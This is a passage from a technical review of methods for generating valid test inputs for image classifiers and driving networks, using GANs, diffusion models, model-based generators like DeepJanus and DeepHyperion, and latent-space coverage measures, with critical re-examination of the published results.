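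| Truncation without mixing | 76% (0.156) | 100% (0.227) | 64% (0.386) |

On MNIST, the rise from 44% to 80% means that 20 of 25 images were valid instead of 11. The 95% confidence intervals are about 27% to 63% and 61% to 91%, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Picking the best of several settings also tends to overstate the gain. On CIFAR-10, the same change in ψ raised the number of valid images only from 13 to 17, which could easily be chance. On Fashion MNIST, 23 of the 25 images were already valid without truncation.

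Compared with no truncation, diversity on MNIST was higher at ψ = 0.9 but about a fifth lower at ψ = 0.6. Both strong truncation settings gave clearly less diversity on all three datasets.

The adaptive setting lowers ψ step by step for each seed until the seed gives an acceptable image. On MNIST it needed 161 seeds to find 15 valid failures, compared with 455 seeds for 20 valid failures at ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10 it saved almost nothing compared with no truncation.

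The last row of the table comes from a simpler search that mixes no styles and lowers ψ until the network's answer changes. The results only partly support the abstract's claim that style mixing finds faults at a higher rate than truncation alone. On Fashion MNIST, truncation alone found 25 valid failures from 93 seeds, and no style-mixing run was as efficient. These failures are interesting because the network got the original image right but failed on a version closer to the average, where a generative model should be most reliable.

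## Generating tests with diffusion and text-to-image models

The VAEs and GANs described so far mostly learned from the same images as the network under test, and testers could at most choose a class. A text-to-image diffusion model accepts a written prompt, such as "a desert road at dusk", and is usually trained on far more images than the network under test, so it can generate images of conditions missing from that network's training data. But the image may not match the prompt, and even one that does may differ from the training data in ways the tester didn't intend.

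### The guidance scale

At each denoising step, text-to-image models usually make two predictions of the noise, one with the prompt and one without, and combine them:

ε̂ = ε₀ + w × (ε_p − ε₀)

Here ε₀ is the prediction without the prompt, ε_p is the prediction with it, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the model uses ε_p, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. If the two predictions for a pixel are 0.2 and 0.3, the model uses 0.34 at w = 1.4 and 0.55 at w = 3.5.

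Raising the guidance scale makes images follow the prompt more closely, but it reduces their variety and can lower their quality. Truncation, which Merabishvili and colleagues tested on GANs, involves a similar trade-off.

The scale affects label preservation because the prompt supplies the expected label. Maryam and colleagues used a scale of 3.5 to create their starting images and 1.4 to alter them. They say these settings encourage variety in the starting images and preserve the label during the search, but by their own description of the scale, the settings should do the opposite. Some altered images may no longer match their labels because of the low setting.

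### Whose distribution?

If a generative model was trained on the same data as the network being tested, "in-distribution" means the same thing for both. A pretrained text-to-image model, however, can generate images that are typical of its own training data but very unlike the network's.

*RBT4DNN* prompted Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, for the view from a camera behind a car's windscreen. The images matched the description, but the height of the view shifted and some cars drove in the opposite direction from the car with the camera. Images from the wrong height are irrelevant if every car has its camera in the same place, but a driving system should handle oncoming traffic even if its training data lacks it. A density model trained on the network's data might reject both kinds of image.

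Testers can reduce the mismatch by fine-tuning the generator on the network's training images. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. RBT4DNN measured the effect with the Kernel Inception Distance, a relative of the Fréchet Inception Distance that works better on small samples. Fine-tuning reduced the distance from the training images by an average of 75% for digits and driving scenes. For faces, the reduction was 1.3% when a model had labelled the training images and 26.4% when people had. These reductions were smaller presumably because Flux, the generator, had already been trained on many faces.

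A low distance means only that the images resemble the training set. The driving images in this experiment came from a simulator, so the "realistic" tests look like simulator output. Fine-tuning also reduces the variety that made a large pretrained model attractive for testing.

### One search, three kinds of generative model

Maryam and colleagues compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models under the genetic algorithm described earlier, which minimises

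fitness(x) = σ_y(x) − max σ_i(x), over all classes i ≠ y

where σ_i(x) is the network's confidence in class i and y is the expected class. A negative value means the network prefers another class, and the search stops.

The VAEs and GANs were trained on each classifier's training set, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned with LoRA. The five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. Each model produced 100 starting images per task, and the search used only those that the classifier labeled as expected. The search ran for up to 250 rounds with 25 images each. The initial random changes were either small (a ten-thousandth of the range of latent values) or large (a thousandth).

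Two people judged each failure, and 364 people took part in total. Each person chose a class for the image or marked it as not belonging to the task. The table gives the number of failures that were valid and kept their label, out of all reported failures.

| Task | Initial change | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small | 2 of 4 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 44 |
| MNIST | Large | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
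| SVHN | Small | 7 of 33 | 5 of 36 | 15 of 66 |
| SVHN | Large | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 5 of 32 | 4 of 46 | 29 of 78 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bear | Small | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 39 of 86 |
| Teddy bear | Large | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza | Small | 21 of 25 | 36 of 87 | 65 of 71 |
| Pizza | Large | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

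These counts are conservative, because an image on which the two assessors disagreed doesn't count as valid.

Diffusion did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Maryam and colleagues report that it produced up to 80% more valid, label-preserving inputs, which matches the pizza result with small changes (65 against the GAN's 36). The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10 with large changes, at 37 against 5. They describe this as a 32-fold difference, but the counts give about sevenfold. On digits with large changes, diffusion was the worst of the three. They suggest that small, plain images are too simple for diffusion to be useful, and that a model pretrained on colour images had to adapt to greyscale ones.

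Even with diffusion, the most advanced generator, only 162 of the 429 reported failures (38%) across the rows with large changes were true failures, compared with 30% for both the VAEs and the GANs. On photographs, the main reason failures were not confirmed was that the label had changed. People recognised something in 82 of the 87 diffusion images for teddy bear, but only 46 still showed a teddy bear. The prompt asked for a teddy bear throughout, so naming the class does not guarantee that the search will keep it.

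The VAEs' ImageNet results come from very few images, because the network recognised only 14 of the 100 teddy bears and 25 of the 100 pizzas they produced as starting images. Feature Perturbations had a perfect score on 20 pizza images, but when Maryam and colleagues used the same GAN architecture with a different search, fewer than half of the pizza failures were true.

Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger changes speed up the search without clearly harming validity or labels. This holds for diffusion on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN true failures fell from 15 to 4 while reported failures rose from 66 to 95.

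### What the better images cost

The table shows the average time to generate one image, with the training time in brackets.

| Dataset | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 ms (6 min) | 0.7 ms (9 min) | 961 ms (405 min) |
| SVHN | 4.1 ms (93 min) | 1.8 ms (86 min) | 1,213 ms (572 min) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 ms (423 min) | 1.7 ms (450 min) | 1,903 ms (362 min) |
| ImageNet | 11.9 ms (2,521 min) | 20.7 ms (21,600 min) | 1,946 ms (30 min) |

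The 30 minutes for ImageNet cover only fine-tuning on single classes. The VAE and GAN learned the whole dataset, and the GAN took 15 days.

On CIFAR-10 with large changes, the diffusion search averaged 14 rounds of 25 images, or about 11 minutes per starting image if the program generates images one at a time. The GAN search took about a second. Diffusion used about 26 minutes of computing for each true failure, and the GAN about 15 seconds. But people had to check about 14 GAN failures to find a true one, and only 2.4 diffusion failures. If human judgement is scarcer than computing time, diffusion is the better choice on this dataset.

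### Turning a written requirement into tests

RBT4DNN replaces the seed with a written requirement. One of its examples comes from the Virginia driving code: if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. The part before the comma that precedes "the network" is the precondition, which describes the input, and the rest is the postcondition, which describes the allowed output. The method works as follows:

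1. It labels the network's training images with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "in the same lane". For digits it measures the strokes. For driving scenes it uses a graph of the objects and their positions, and for faces and animals it puts yes-or-no questions to a vision-language model.
2. It selects the images that meet the precondition.
3. It fine-tunes Flux on these images, with the precondition as their caption.
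4. It prompts the fine-tuned model with the precondition to generate new images.
5. It runs the network on them and reports a failure if the output violates the postcondition.

The method relies on each generated image meeting the precondition. It doesn't start from a seed, so it doesn't need to assume that a change preserved the seed's label. The developers checked whether images met the precondition using classifiers trained to recognise the glossary terms. Across 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving, 91.9% of images passed on average. For driving, the average was 82.3%, with individual requirements ranging from 65% to 97%.

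The classifiers accepted only about 95% of real driving images that met the preconditions, so the true rate may be higher than 82.3%. But the classifiers and the generator learned from the same labels, which contain errors, so both could make the same mistakes. Among ten rejected real photographs labelled as showing a person with eyeglasses and wavy hair, one showed no eyeglasses and four showed no wavy hair.

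Several of the developers inspected 30 failing images from each of the ten test sets in which more than a tenth of tests failed. They agreed that all 300 looked realistic, and they reported false positive rates below 11.5%. These rates are the share of all tests that failed without meeting the precondition, not the share of failures that were false. Under one requirement, the car should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. The reported rate for this requirement was 11.3%, but all 30 inspected failures showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was probably right not to accelerate.

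The developers suspected that the generator had not learned the distance. They removed training images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned the generator again. Only one of 1,000 new tests then failed, and that image did not meet the precondition either.

A second requirement, to slow down at a red or yellow light, produced many failures that did meet the precondition. The lights in these images were red but far away, so the fault may lie in the requirement, which doesn't specify a distance. In the ImageNet tests, three classifiers had to label any insect as some kind of insect, and the images that all three failed on were often labelled as flowers. One image shows a moth on a daisy, so "daisy" is a reasonable label for it.

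### Changing features that shouldn't matter

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach. It starts from images on which the network meets a requirement and uses a diffusion model to change features that the requirement doesn't mention. For the rule about not accelerating towards a nearby vehicle, it changed the vehicle's colour or type. A vision-language model then looked for features shared by the failing images, and the next round of tests concentrated on those. Blue, green and teal vehicles consistently caused failures, and trucks were the most frequent type among the failing images. Teal was not among the colours the testers had supplied.

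The approach depends on the edited feature being independent of the precondition. That seems safe to assume for a car's colour, but less safe for another of their examples, a network that detects large rocks in Mars rover photographs and failed when they added a dust storm. If the dust hides the rocks, the network cannot detect them, so each image needs a check that the rocks are still visible.

### New seasons and places for a simulated car

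*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion models to repaint the camera images from a driving simulator. The network steers using the repainted images, while the simulator still computes the car's movement. A wrong steering angle can therefore cause a crash in the simulation, whereas DeepRoad's GAN-based weather tests only compared steering angles on separate images.

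They compiled 52 conditions, covering weather, seasons, times of day and places, and tested nine. They left out rain and snow because a slippery road can change the correct way to drive. They did test "winter", though, and a diffusion model may well draw snow for that. They used three strategies:

- *Instruction editing* gives the model the image and a command such as "change season to autumn". One scale controls how closely the result follows the command and another how much of the original it keeps. If the first is too high, the road can change shape. If the second is too high, the edit may not happen.
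- *Inpainting* keeps the pixels of the road and repaints everything else.
- *Inpainting with refinement* then reworks the whole image so that the parts fit together, using the edges in the original as a guide.

To check the result, a separate network marks the road in the original and the repainted image, and the program scores how well the two road areas match from 0 to 1. Baresi and colleagues rejected images that scored below 0.9. They tested this check on 108 image pairs, half of which it had accepted, by asking people whether the road was the same. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs. Of these, 3 of the 51 accepted pairs were invalid and 16 of the 36 rejected pairs were valid. The paper reports that 3% were wrongly accepted, which is a share of all 87 pairs. The error rate among accepted pairs is about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 16%.

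The table shows the share of images that the check rejected and the number of failures (collisions or lane departures), which is summed from the published results for each of four steering networks. Baresi and colleagues grouped the conditions by how badly a VAE trained on the network's data reconstructed them.

| Strategy | Rejected | Failures, familiar conditions | Failures, intermediate | Failures, unfamiliar | Total |
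|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 48% | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The 600 total failures are about 20 times the 31 found in the simulator's own conditions. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage because each network drove under nine of the new conditions, in three versions, but under only a handful of built-in ones.

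Instruction editing accounts for more than two thirds of the failures, and people rated its images as the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the unrealistic images may have misled the networks. The road check can't rule this out because it examines only the road. Inpainting copies the road from the original image, so its images are almost certain to pass the check, and an inpainted night scene can have a road in daylight.

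The grouping by familiarity is also weak for inpainting. The average VAE error for instruction editing ranged from 0.074 for familiar conditions to 0.218 for unfamiliar ones, but for inpainting it ranged only from 0.067 to 0.078. By this measure, inpainted dust storms, forests and nights were about as familiar to the network as sunny scenes made by instruction editing.

Diffusion models were too slow to run inside the simulation, taking 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and consecutive frames could look very different. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a faster GAN to imitate the diffusion model's output for each condition and strategy. The GAN took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test run by only 2%. The people in their study judged the diffusion images, so the error rates above may not apply to the GAN's images.

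In a more detailed simulator with other traffic, InterFuser, a system that combines cameras with LiDAR, committed no infractions on the original images, but on the repainted ones it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. For this test, the check also covered vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights. It compares the areas these objects occupy, so a traffic light that changed from red to green would presumably still pass. Somebody would have to look at the lights in those 25 cases before counting them as true failures.

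*HorizonWeaver* (2026) describes a scene editor that covers a wider range of driving conditions, including rain, snow, fog, seasons and times of day. Rain and snow are less of a problem for a network that only has to find the vehicles in an image, as long as they remain visible, because slippery roads don't change the correct answer.

### Ignored prompts and altered objects

An edit can also fail even when the image looks normal. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a study of networks that rely on misleading cues such as the background, InstructPix2Pix redrew the main object in 75% to 81% of edits that should have left it unchanged. If an edit meant to change only the background also changes the bird in front of it, a wrong answer doesn't show that the background caused the error. Baresi and colleagues also used InstructPix2Pix for instruction editing.

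On one set of bird photographs edited by inpainting, a vision-language model judged that 92.5% of the requested edits had been made. A detector trained to recognise the backgrounds found the new background in only 53% of the edits that the vision-language model accepted.

A prompt that names a class can also produce an image that doesn't show it. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026), a paper on correcting vision-language models, used GPT-4o to check 78,872 generated images. GPT-4o flagged 16,992 (22%) for not showing the intended answer and 12,207 for having the answer written on them as text. An image with the answer written on it could pass a check of its content, but a network that can read could get the answer from the text.

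*HorizonWeaver* combines two automatic checks for edits that remove an object from a scene. A vision-language model discards images that look artificial, and an edge comparison discards images whose structure has changed. Using both makes sense because neither is reliable alone. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that vision-language models agreed with people only about 70% of the time when judging driving scenes. It also describes diffusion models that ignored details in the prompt, such as the colour of a person's clothing, and produced sequences whose frames did not fit together. Testing a requirement about a pedestrian in dark clothes would therefore need a check of the clothing colour as well as a general check that the image looks real.

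## Generating tests from a model of the input domain

Model-based generators such as DeepJanus change the numbers in a hand-designed description of the input, check the result against constraints, and render it as an image or a simulated scene. Methods that use latent vectors or prompts instead leave most of the image to a generative model.

Generating tests from a model of the input domain is attractive because the inputs can be valid by construction. If every description that meets the model's constraints renders as a valid input, testers don't need a density model or human judges to check validity. This requires constraints that rule out every meaningless description and a renderer that turns the rest into faithful images.

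### DeepJanus on handwritten digits

DeepJanus, a tool by Riccio and Tonella, uses a program called Potrace to convert an MNIST digit into a series of Bézier curves. Potrace makes the image pure black and white, removes specks and traces the remaining shapes. Each Bézier curve is a smooth curve defined by a start point, an end point and control points that set how it bends between them. DeepJanus picks one of these points at random, moves it a short distance and redraws the curves as a 28 by 28 greyscale image. The curves can't represent noise or a grey background, so the new image has neither.

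The tool searches for pairs of nearly identical digits, one that the network gets right and one that it gets wrong. Riccio and Tonella call the set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours. For each digit x, DeepJanus computes a margin m(x), the same measure that Maryam and colleagues' search minimises: the network's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other. DeepJanus then minimises the following score for a pair a, b:

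m(a) × m(b) if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise

If the margins are 0.85 and 0.10, the score is their product, 0.085, and it falls as either digit gets closer to failure. It reaches −1 only when one digit passes and the other fails. Two failures also have a positive product, so a pair entirely past the frontier scores badly.

A second objective rewards pairs that are far from those already found and whose two members are close together. DeepJanus adds a new pair to its archive if the pair is far enough from its nearest neighbour there. Otherwise, it compares the new pair with that neighbour and keeps only the one whose members are closer together.

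Riccio and Tonella argue that a failing digit with a nearly identical passing twin is likely to be valid. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee validity, because which twin passes depends on the network's output. If both digits have a shape halfway between 5 and 6, the network may classify one as a 5 and the other as a 6, and people may not be able to label either.

They use this to measure a network's quality, since a good network should fail only on digits that people also find hard. They tested two versions of one digit classifier, with accuracies of 99.11% and 84.34%, and showed Mechanical Turk workers 90 failing digits from each. The workers assigned the seed's class to 69 of the more accurate network's failures and 82 of the less accurate one's.

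The count of 69 may be too high. Only one person judged each digit, and the workers had to choose one of the ten classes, so a lucky guess counted. On a scale from −2 (not at all confident) to 2 (very confident), their average confidence was 0.46 for these 69 answers, closer to "borderline" than to "quite confident", and 1.52 for the poor network's 82. Riccio and Tonella adopted a definition two years later that requires a confident label, and some of the 69 would probably not be valid under it.

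### A road as a list of points

For driving, DeepJanus describes a road by the control points of its centre line and joins them with another kind of smooth curve. The starting roads have ten control points, each 25 metres from the last. The BeamNG driving simulator renders a two-lane asphalt road with grass on both sides on a clear day, and a network steers the car from the simulated camera. A road must meet three constraints:

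- It starts and ends at different points.
- It fits inside a square of fixed size.
- It doesn't cross itself.

The road model avoids the problem of label preservation because the car should stay in its lane on any road it can drive, whereas a changed image of a 5 may no longer show a 5. DeepJanus therefore measures how close the car's centre comes to the edge of the lane and reports a failure when the centre crosses it.

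Riccio and Tonella again compared two networks of the same design, one trained on 30 varied roads and the other on a single winding road. They counted a frontier road as valid if its tightest bend had a radius of at least 47 feet (about 14 metres), the minimum in an American highway design guideline for the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. Only 1 of the well-trained network's 142 frontier roads was valid, and its tightest bend exceeded the minimum by less than half a foot. For the poorly trained network, 56 of 229 were valid.

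They take this as good news about the well-trained network, which fails almost only on roads that engineers shouldn't build. The result also shows that the three constraints did not guarantee validity, because 141 of the 142 roads met all three but broke a rule that the model left out. That rule would have been easy to add, since a program can compute a road's tightest radius from its points.

It is less clear whether they should have. The invalid roads had an average minimum radius of 37 feet. At 15 miles per hour, such a bend requires a sideways acceleration of about 0.4 g, which ordinary tyres on dry asphalt can provide, so a car could probably take it. Real roads also don't all follow current guidelines. If the car must also handle hairpins or car park ramps, some of the 141 failures might be real.

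### DeepHyperion and feature maps

A list of failures doesn't show which kinds of input cause them. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, use the same digit and road models to fill a map whose axes are features that people can interpret. One axis might be how bold a digit is and the other how far it slants, and each cell holds the input with the lowest margin found for that combination. For digits, the search works as follows:

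1. It converts 900 images of the digit 5 into curves and selects the 800 that differ most in their features.
2. It places each digit in the cell that matches its features, and keeps only the one with the lowest margin in each cell.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and moves one point of the digit in it.
4. It puts the new digit in the matching cell if that cell is empty or the new digit has a lower margin than the one there.
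5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the time runs out, which was one hour for digits and ten for roads.

Because the search picks cells at random instead of always taking the worst failure, it spreads across the map.

The developers defined the axes by labelling 630 digits and 440 roads by hand, agreeing on features that describe them, and looking for formulas that match their ratings.

| Feature | How the program measures it | Correlation with human ratings |
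|---|---|---|
| Digit: discontinuity | Total distance between separate pieces | 0.90 |
| Digit: boldness | Number of light pixels | 0.67 |
| Digit: slant | Slope of a line fitted to the non-black pixels | 0.43 |
| Digit: smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 0.05 |
| Road: range of directions | Number of 10-degree sectors the road points towards | 0.66 |
| Road: complexity | Number of turns of more than 5 degrees | 0.63 |
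| Road: smoothness | Smallest radius of curvature | 0.58 |

They dropped the smoothness of digits, on which even the human raters often disagreed. They kept slant, but its formula matches people's ratings only loosely, so a cell labelled "strongly slanted" may contain digits that don't look slanted.

DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of digit features. For the pair slant and boldness, it found failures in over 250 more cells than DeepJanus or DLFuzz did in the same time. On roads, it found failures in 53 cells on average with its best pair of features, about ten times as many as DeepJanus.

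The raw totals differ even more, with 1,163 to 7,292 failing digits per run against 43 for DeepJanus and 111 for DLFuzz. The cell counts are more informative than these totals, which are not a fair comparison because DeepJanus discards failures that resemble earlier ones and its total probably includes only those it kept.

Zohdinasab and colleagues also looked for cells in which more than 80% of the generated inputs failed. Thin digits that lean to the left were very likely to fail, and a developer could respond by collecting more of them. Bold 5s often failed when a stroke closed into a loop. Zohdinasab and colleagues explain that such a digit can be taken for a 6 or a 9, so the network may be right. The method only requires a digit's points to stay inside the image, and repeatedly moving them slightly can turn a 5 into something else. People did not check the failures in the evaluation,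 so the expected label may be wrong in some of the map regions with the highest failure rates.

The road maps are harder to use. Their clearest failure regions have axes that describe the car's behaviour, such as its average position in the lane and how much its steering varies. A car that drives near the edge of its lane is already close to leaving it, so these regions don't show which roads cause failures. The map that used only road properties (the number of turns and the tightest bend) had no region of very likely failure.

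Two later tools build on the map. *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (2021), by the same developers, reports that an improved version found significantly more failures for five of six feature pairs. *DeepAtash Focused Test Generation for Deep Learning Systems* (2023) presents a search that targets a single cell of the map, for testers who have noticed a particular kind of input in actual use. It produced up to 29 times as many targeted failures as the baseline.

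### A well-formed description of a bad image

DeepJanus produced very few true failures when Riccio and Tonella applied the same curves to SVHN house numbers, even though SVHN also contains digits and the curves were as well formed as those for MNIST. Potrace begins by reducing the image to black and white, which discards the colours and shadows of a photograph.

No constraint on the curves would have fixed this, because the information was lost before the search started. A tester could easily detect the problem by converting some seeds to curves and back without moving any points. If people can't read the copies, or the network already misclassifies them, the fault is in the model of the input, not in the network's handling of unusual shapes.

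### Simulators and real cameras

A driving simulator is a much richer model of the same kind. It describes the road, weather, light and other vehicles, and renders what a camera would see. Because the simulator stores the position of every object, it can also compute the correct answer. BeamNG's autopilot computes the best steering angle geometrically, and Riccio and Tonella trained their networks on its driving. *3DB* (2021) presents a tool that uses a renderer to find changes to an object or scene that cause an image classifier to make mistakes.

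*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, defines the reality gap as the difference between something obtained in simulation and its real-world counterpart. The gap can be in the images, because a rendered road lacks some of the texture and sensor noise of a photograph, or in the physics, such as how the tyres grip. Some simulators give different results when a tester runs the same test twice. The survey treats this inconsistency as a separate problem, although it makes the gap harder to measure.

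The gap didn't arise in the DeepJanus experiments because the networks were trained to drive on images from BeamNG. For a network trained on real photographs, rendered frames are out-of-distribution, and some failures may come from the rendering alone.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about images. The study rendered scenes inside a car, with objects such as a phone, a drinks can or a baby seat, and rebuilt 53 of them in a real vehicle. For 89% of the features compared, the system under test was either right on both versions or wrong on both. This is encouraging, and no physics was involved. But the figure includes features that the system got right in both versions. If a system were right 90% of the time on each set and its mistakes were unrelated, its results would still match 82% of the time. The share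 of simulated failures that recurred in the real vehicle would be a better test.

Evidence from robots is more mixed. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compared the effects of disturbances on a simulated robot and a physical one. Simulation revealed 67% of the disturbances that made the physical robot fail. Another 28 disturbances looked harmless in simulation but sent the physical robot out of bounds, possibly because of differences in friction, lighting or camera behaviour. The paper concludes that simulation is useful for finding real failures but that passing in simulation doesn't prove safety.

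*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulation built to match it closely. Even with this faithful twin, only some test outcomes carried over.

Two studies of robot arms reached opposite conclusions about how closely performance in simulation tracks performance in reality. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) found only a weak relationship, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.58 on six shared tasks. The gap was largest for tasks that need precise contact, such as hanging up mugs or inserting tubes. *REALM* (2025) found a high correlation across nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real runs. REALM used a simulation built to match a particular real robot set-up, which may explain part of the difference, along with the choice of tasks. Both studies measured overall performance, so neither shows how often an individual failure recurs.

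These results support treating a simulated failure as a lead to check. A tester can try to reproduce a random sample of the failures with real equipment, as in the in-car study, and estimate what share of the rest are real. Passing in simulation is weaker evidence, especially where contact or grip matters.

### The cost of a model and the domains without one

Someone has to write the description, constraints and renderer for each new domain. Riccio and Tonella could take MNIST's curves from an existing program, but DeepHyperion also needed more than a thousand hand-labelled examples to define its axes, and its developers warn that the method can be difficult to apply to systems with complex inputs. Running the tests can also be slow. A digit classifier processes an image in milliseconds, but a simulated drive takes minutes, and DeepJanus found about five road failures in each ten-hour run.

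Makers of cars and aircraft can accept these costs more easily because they already maintain simulators. The approach is easier still to apply to tabular data, because a generator can change a record's fields directly under rules like those of Simonetto and colleagues. No image has to be rendered, so the record is both the description and the input.

Ordinary photographs are the hardest to model, which is why Riccio and Tonella did not run DeepJanus on ImageNet. A renderer can draw individual objects, but somebody must supply a three-dimensional model of each one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many animals and foods whose variation is hard to describe with a few parameters. Medical scans presumably pose a similar problem, since a tester would need to describe how a disease changes the image.

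## Measuring coverage over learned features

Zohdinasab and colleagues relied on hand-defined features to map which combinations their digits had tried. Other researchers take the features from a VAE, so they can also handle photographs and other inputs that are hard to describe. They count the combinations of learned features in a test set and use the count, like neuron coverage, to judge whether a network needs more tests.

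A coverage measure should ignore invalid tests because they can make a test set look more complete than it is. In Dola and colleagues' LeNet-1 experiment, for example, DeepXplore's invalid tests raised neuron coverage from 69% to 81%, so a tester aiming for 80% would have stopped too early.

### Counting combinations

The counting method comes from combinatorial interaction testing, a technique for ordinary software with many settings. A program with ten settings and five possible values for each has 9,765,625 configurations, which is too many to test. Testers instead ensure that every pair or triple of values occurs in at least one test, assuming that most faults depend on only a few settings.

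Byun and Rayadurgam were the first to apply the idea to a VAE's latent space, in a measure called manifold combinatorial coverage. They divided each latent dimension into intervals and counted the combinations of intervals across all dimensions that a test set hit. Eight dimensions with ten intervals each give 100 million combinations, so 10,000 tests can hit at most 0.01% of them.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, put the number of full combinations at around 10^81 for several of their datasets. They also point out that a VAE's encoder returns a vector for any image, so even television static can raise measured coverage.

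### How Input Distribution Coverage works

Dola and colleagues' alternative, Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), discards invalid tests first and then counts only small combinations:

1. An out-of-distribution detector rejects tests that don't fit the training data. Dola and colleagues mostly used likelihood regret, and calibrated it against several other datasets, random noise and images of a single colour.
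2. A VAE's encoder turns each remaining test into a latent vector.
3. The program drops "noise" dimensions, in which the encoder gives nearly the same value to every image.
4. It discards vectors that lie unusually close to the centre of the latent space or unusually far from it.
5. It divides each remaining dimension into intervals that are equally probable under the standard bell curve.
6. It counts the combinations of t intervals that the tests hit, and divides by the number of possible combinations.

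Suppose the VAE has eight useful dimensions with ten intervals each. There are 28 ways to choose two dimensions and 100 pairs of intervals for each, so there are 2,800 pairs to cover. For triples, there are 56 choices of dimensions and 1,000 combinations for each, which makes 56,000. Each test covers 28 pairs and 56 triples, so covering all the triples takes at least 1,000 tests. With 1,000 random vectors, only about 63% of the triples would be covered because many combinations would repeat.

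Step 3 matters because noise dimensions make full coverage impossible. If one of the eight dimensions were noise, every image would fall into one of its two middle intervals. A test set then could not cover 16,800 of the 56,000 triples, so its score could not exceed 70%.

### Combinations that are too improbable

Step 4 keeps only the vectors in a shell around the centre, where nearly all random vectors fall. The tester chooses a target density d, the share of the distribution that the shell must contain. With five dimensions and d = 0.9999, the shell covers distances from 0.25 to 5.22. Dola and colleagues suggest a density such as 0.95 for non-critical systems and 0.99999 for critical ones.

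A combination of intervals is infeasible if no vector with those values lies inside the shell. IDC leaves infeasible combinations out of the total, so a test set can still reach 100%. In the worked example with d = 0.9999, no combination is infeasible. The most extreme combination has three dimensions in their outermost intervals, which begin at 1.28. A vector can satisfy it at a distance of 2.2 from the centre, and the shell extends to about 5.8. The rule has more effect when a tester wants only rare inputs and sets an inner limit as well as an outer one.

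### Does the score follow variety?

Dola and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a set of artificial images each showing a square, an ellipse or a heart. Because a program drew the images from five known features (shape, size, rotation and two coordinates), they could control the variety of a test set exactly. They compared adding images with a new feature value to adding about nine times as many images with no new value. Adding the images with new values raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons.

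In one case, a test set with shapes of two sizes covered 60.6% of the triples. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised coverage to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the original two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. The pattern didn't hold for rotation, probably because a square looks the same after every quarter turn.

This is good evidence that IDC responds to variety when the features are simple and the VAE can learn them. The evidence from real images is less clear. Dola and colleagues split the MNIST test set into digits that lean left and digits that lean right. IDC was 59.3% for the full set but only 36.3% and 32.8% for the two parts. They attribute the drop to reduced variety, but the parts are also smaller. If the latent vectors followed the bell curve exactly, 10,000 tests would cover about 71% of the triples with the 20 intervals they used, and 5,000 tests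 would cover about 46%. Much of the drop could therefore come from the smaller number of tests.

### Does it ignore invalid tests and track failures?

IDC ignores every test that its detector rejects, so its resistance to invalid tests depends on the detector. Three detectors accepted between 1,628 and 1,845 of 2,000 CIFAR-10 tests from DeepTest and DeepXplore. IDC's detector excluded nearly all the MNIST digits that DeepTest had brightened, although people could presumably read many of them. The detector also takes over two hours on 10,000 MNIST images, more than 99% of the running time, while the VAE encodes them in seconds.

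Dola and colleagues compared IDC with six measures based on neurons, using only tests that the detector had accepted. The comparison shows how the measures respond to new valid tests but doesn't show how much invalid tests inflate them. IDC rose by less than 1% in 5 of 25 cases, while the measure that counts unusually high neuron outputs did so in 19. Overall, IDC was not significantly more sensitive than that measure or than one based on distances between neuron outputs.

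They also report a correlation of 0.99 to 1 between IDC and the number of failures, but almost any measure that grows as tests accumulate would do nearly as well in their experiment. They started with the test images in one interval of a latent dimension and added the images from the next interval, 20 times in all. Each set contained all the earlier ones, so neither coverage nor the number of failures could fall. The images were real and correctly labelled, so the failures were genuine, but the experiment doesn't show that IDC can pick the better of two sets of equal size.

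In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) compared four measures, including IDC, with the fault detection rate, the share of a network's faults that a test set reveals. All four were strongly related to it, but the relationships were usually far from linear and their shapes varied widely between networks. An IDC of 60% could therefore correspond to different fault detection rates in two networks. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can directly substitute for fault detection.

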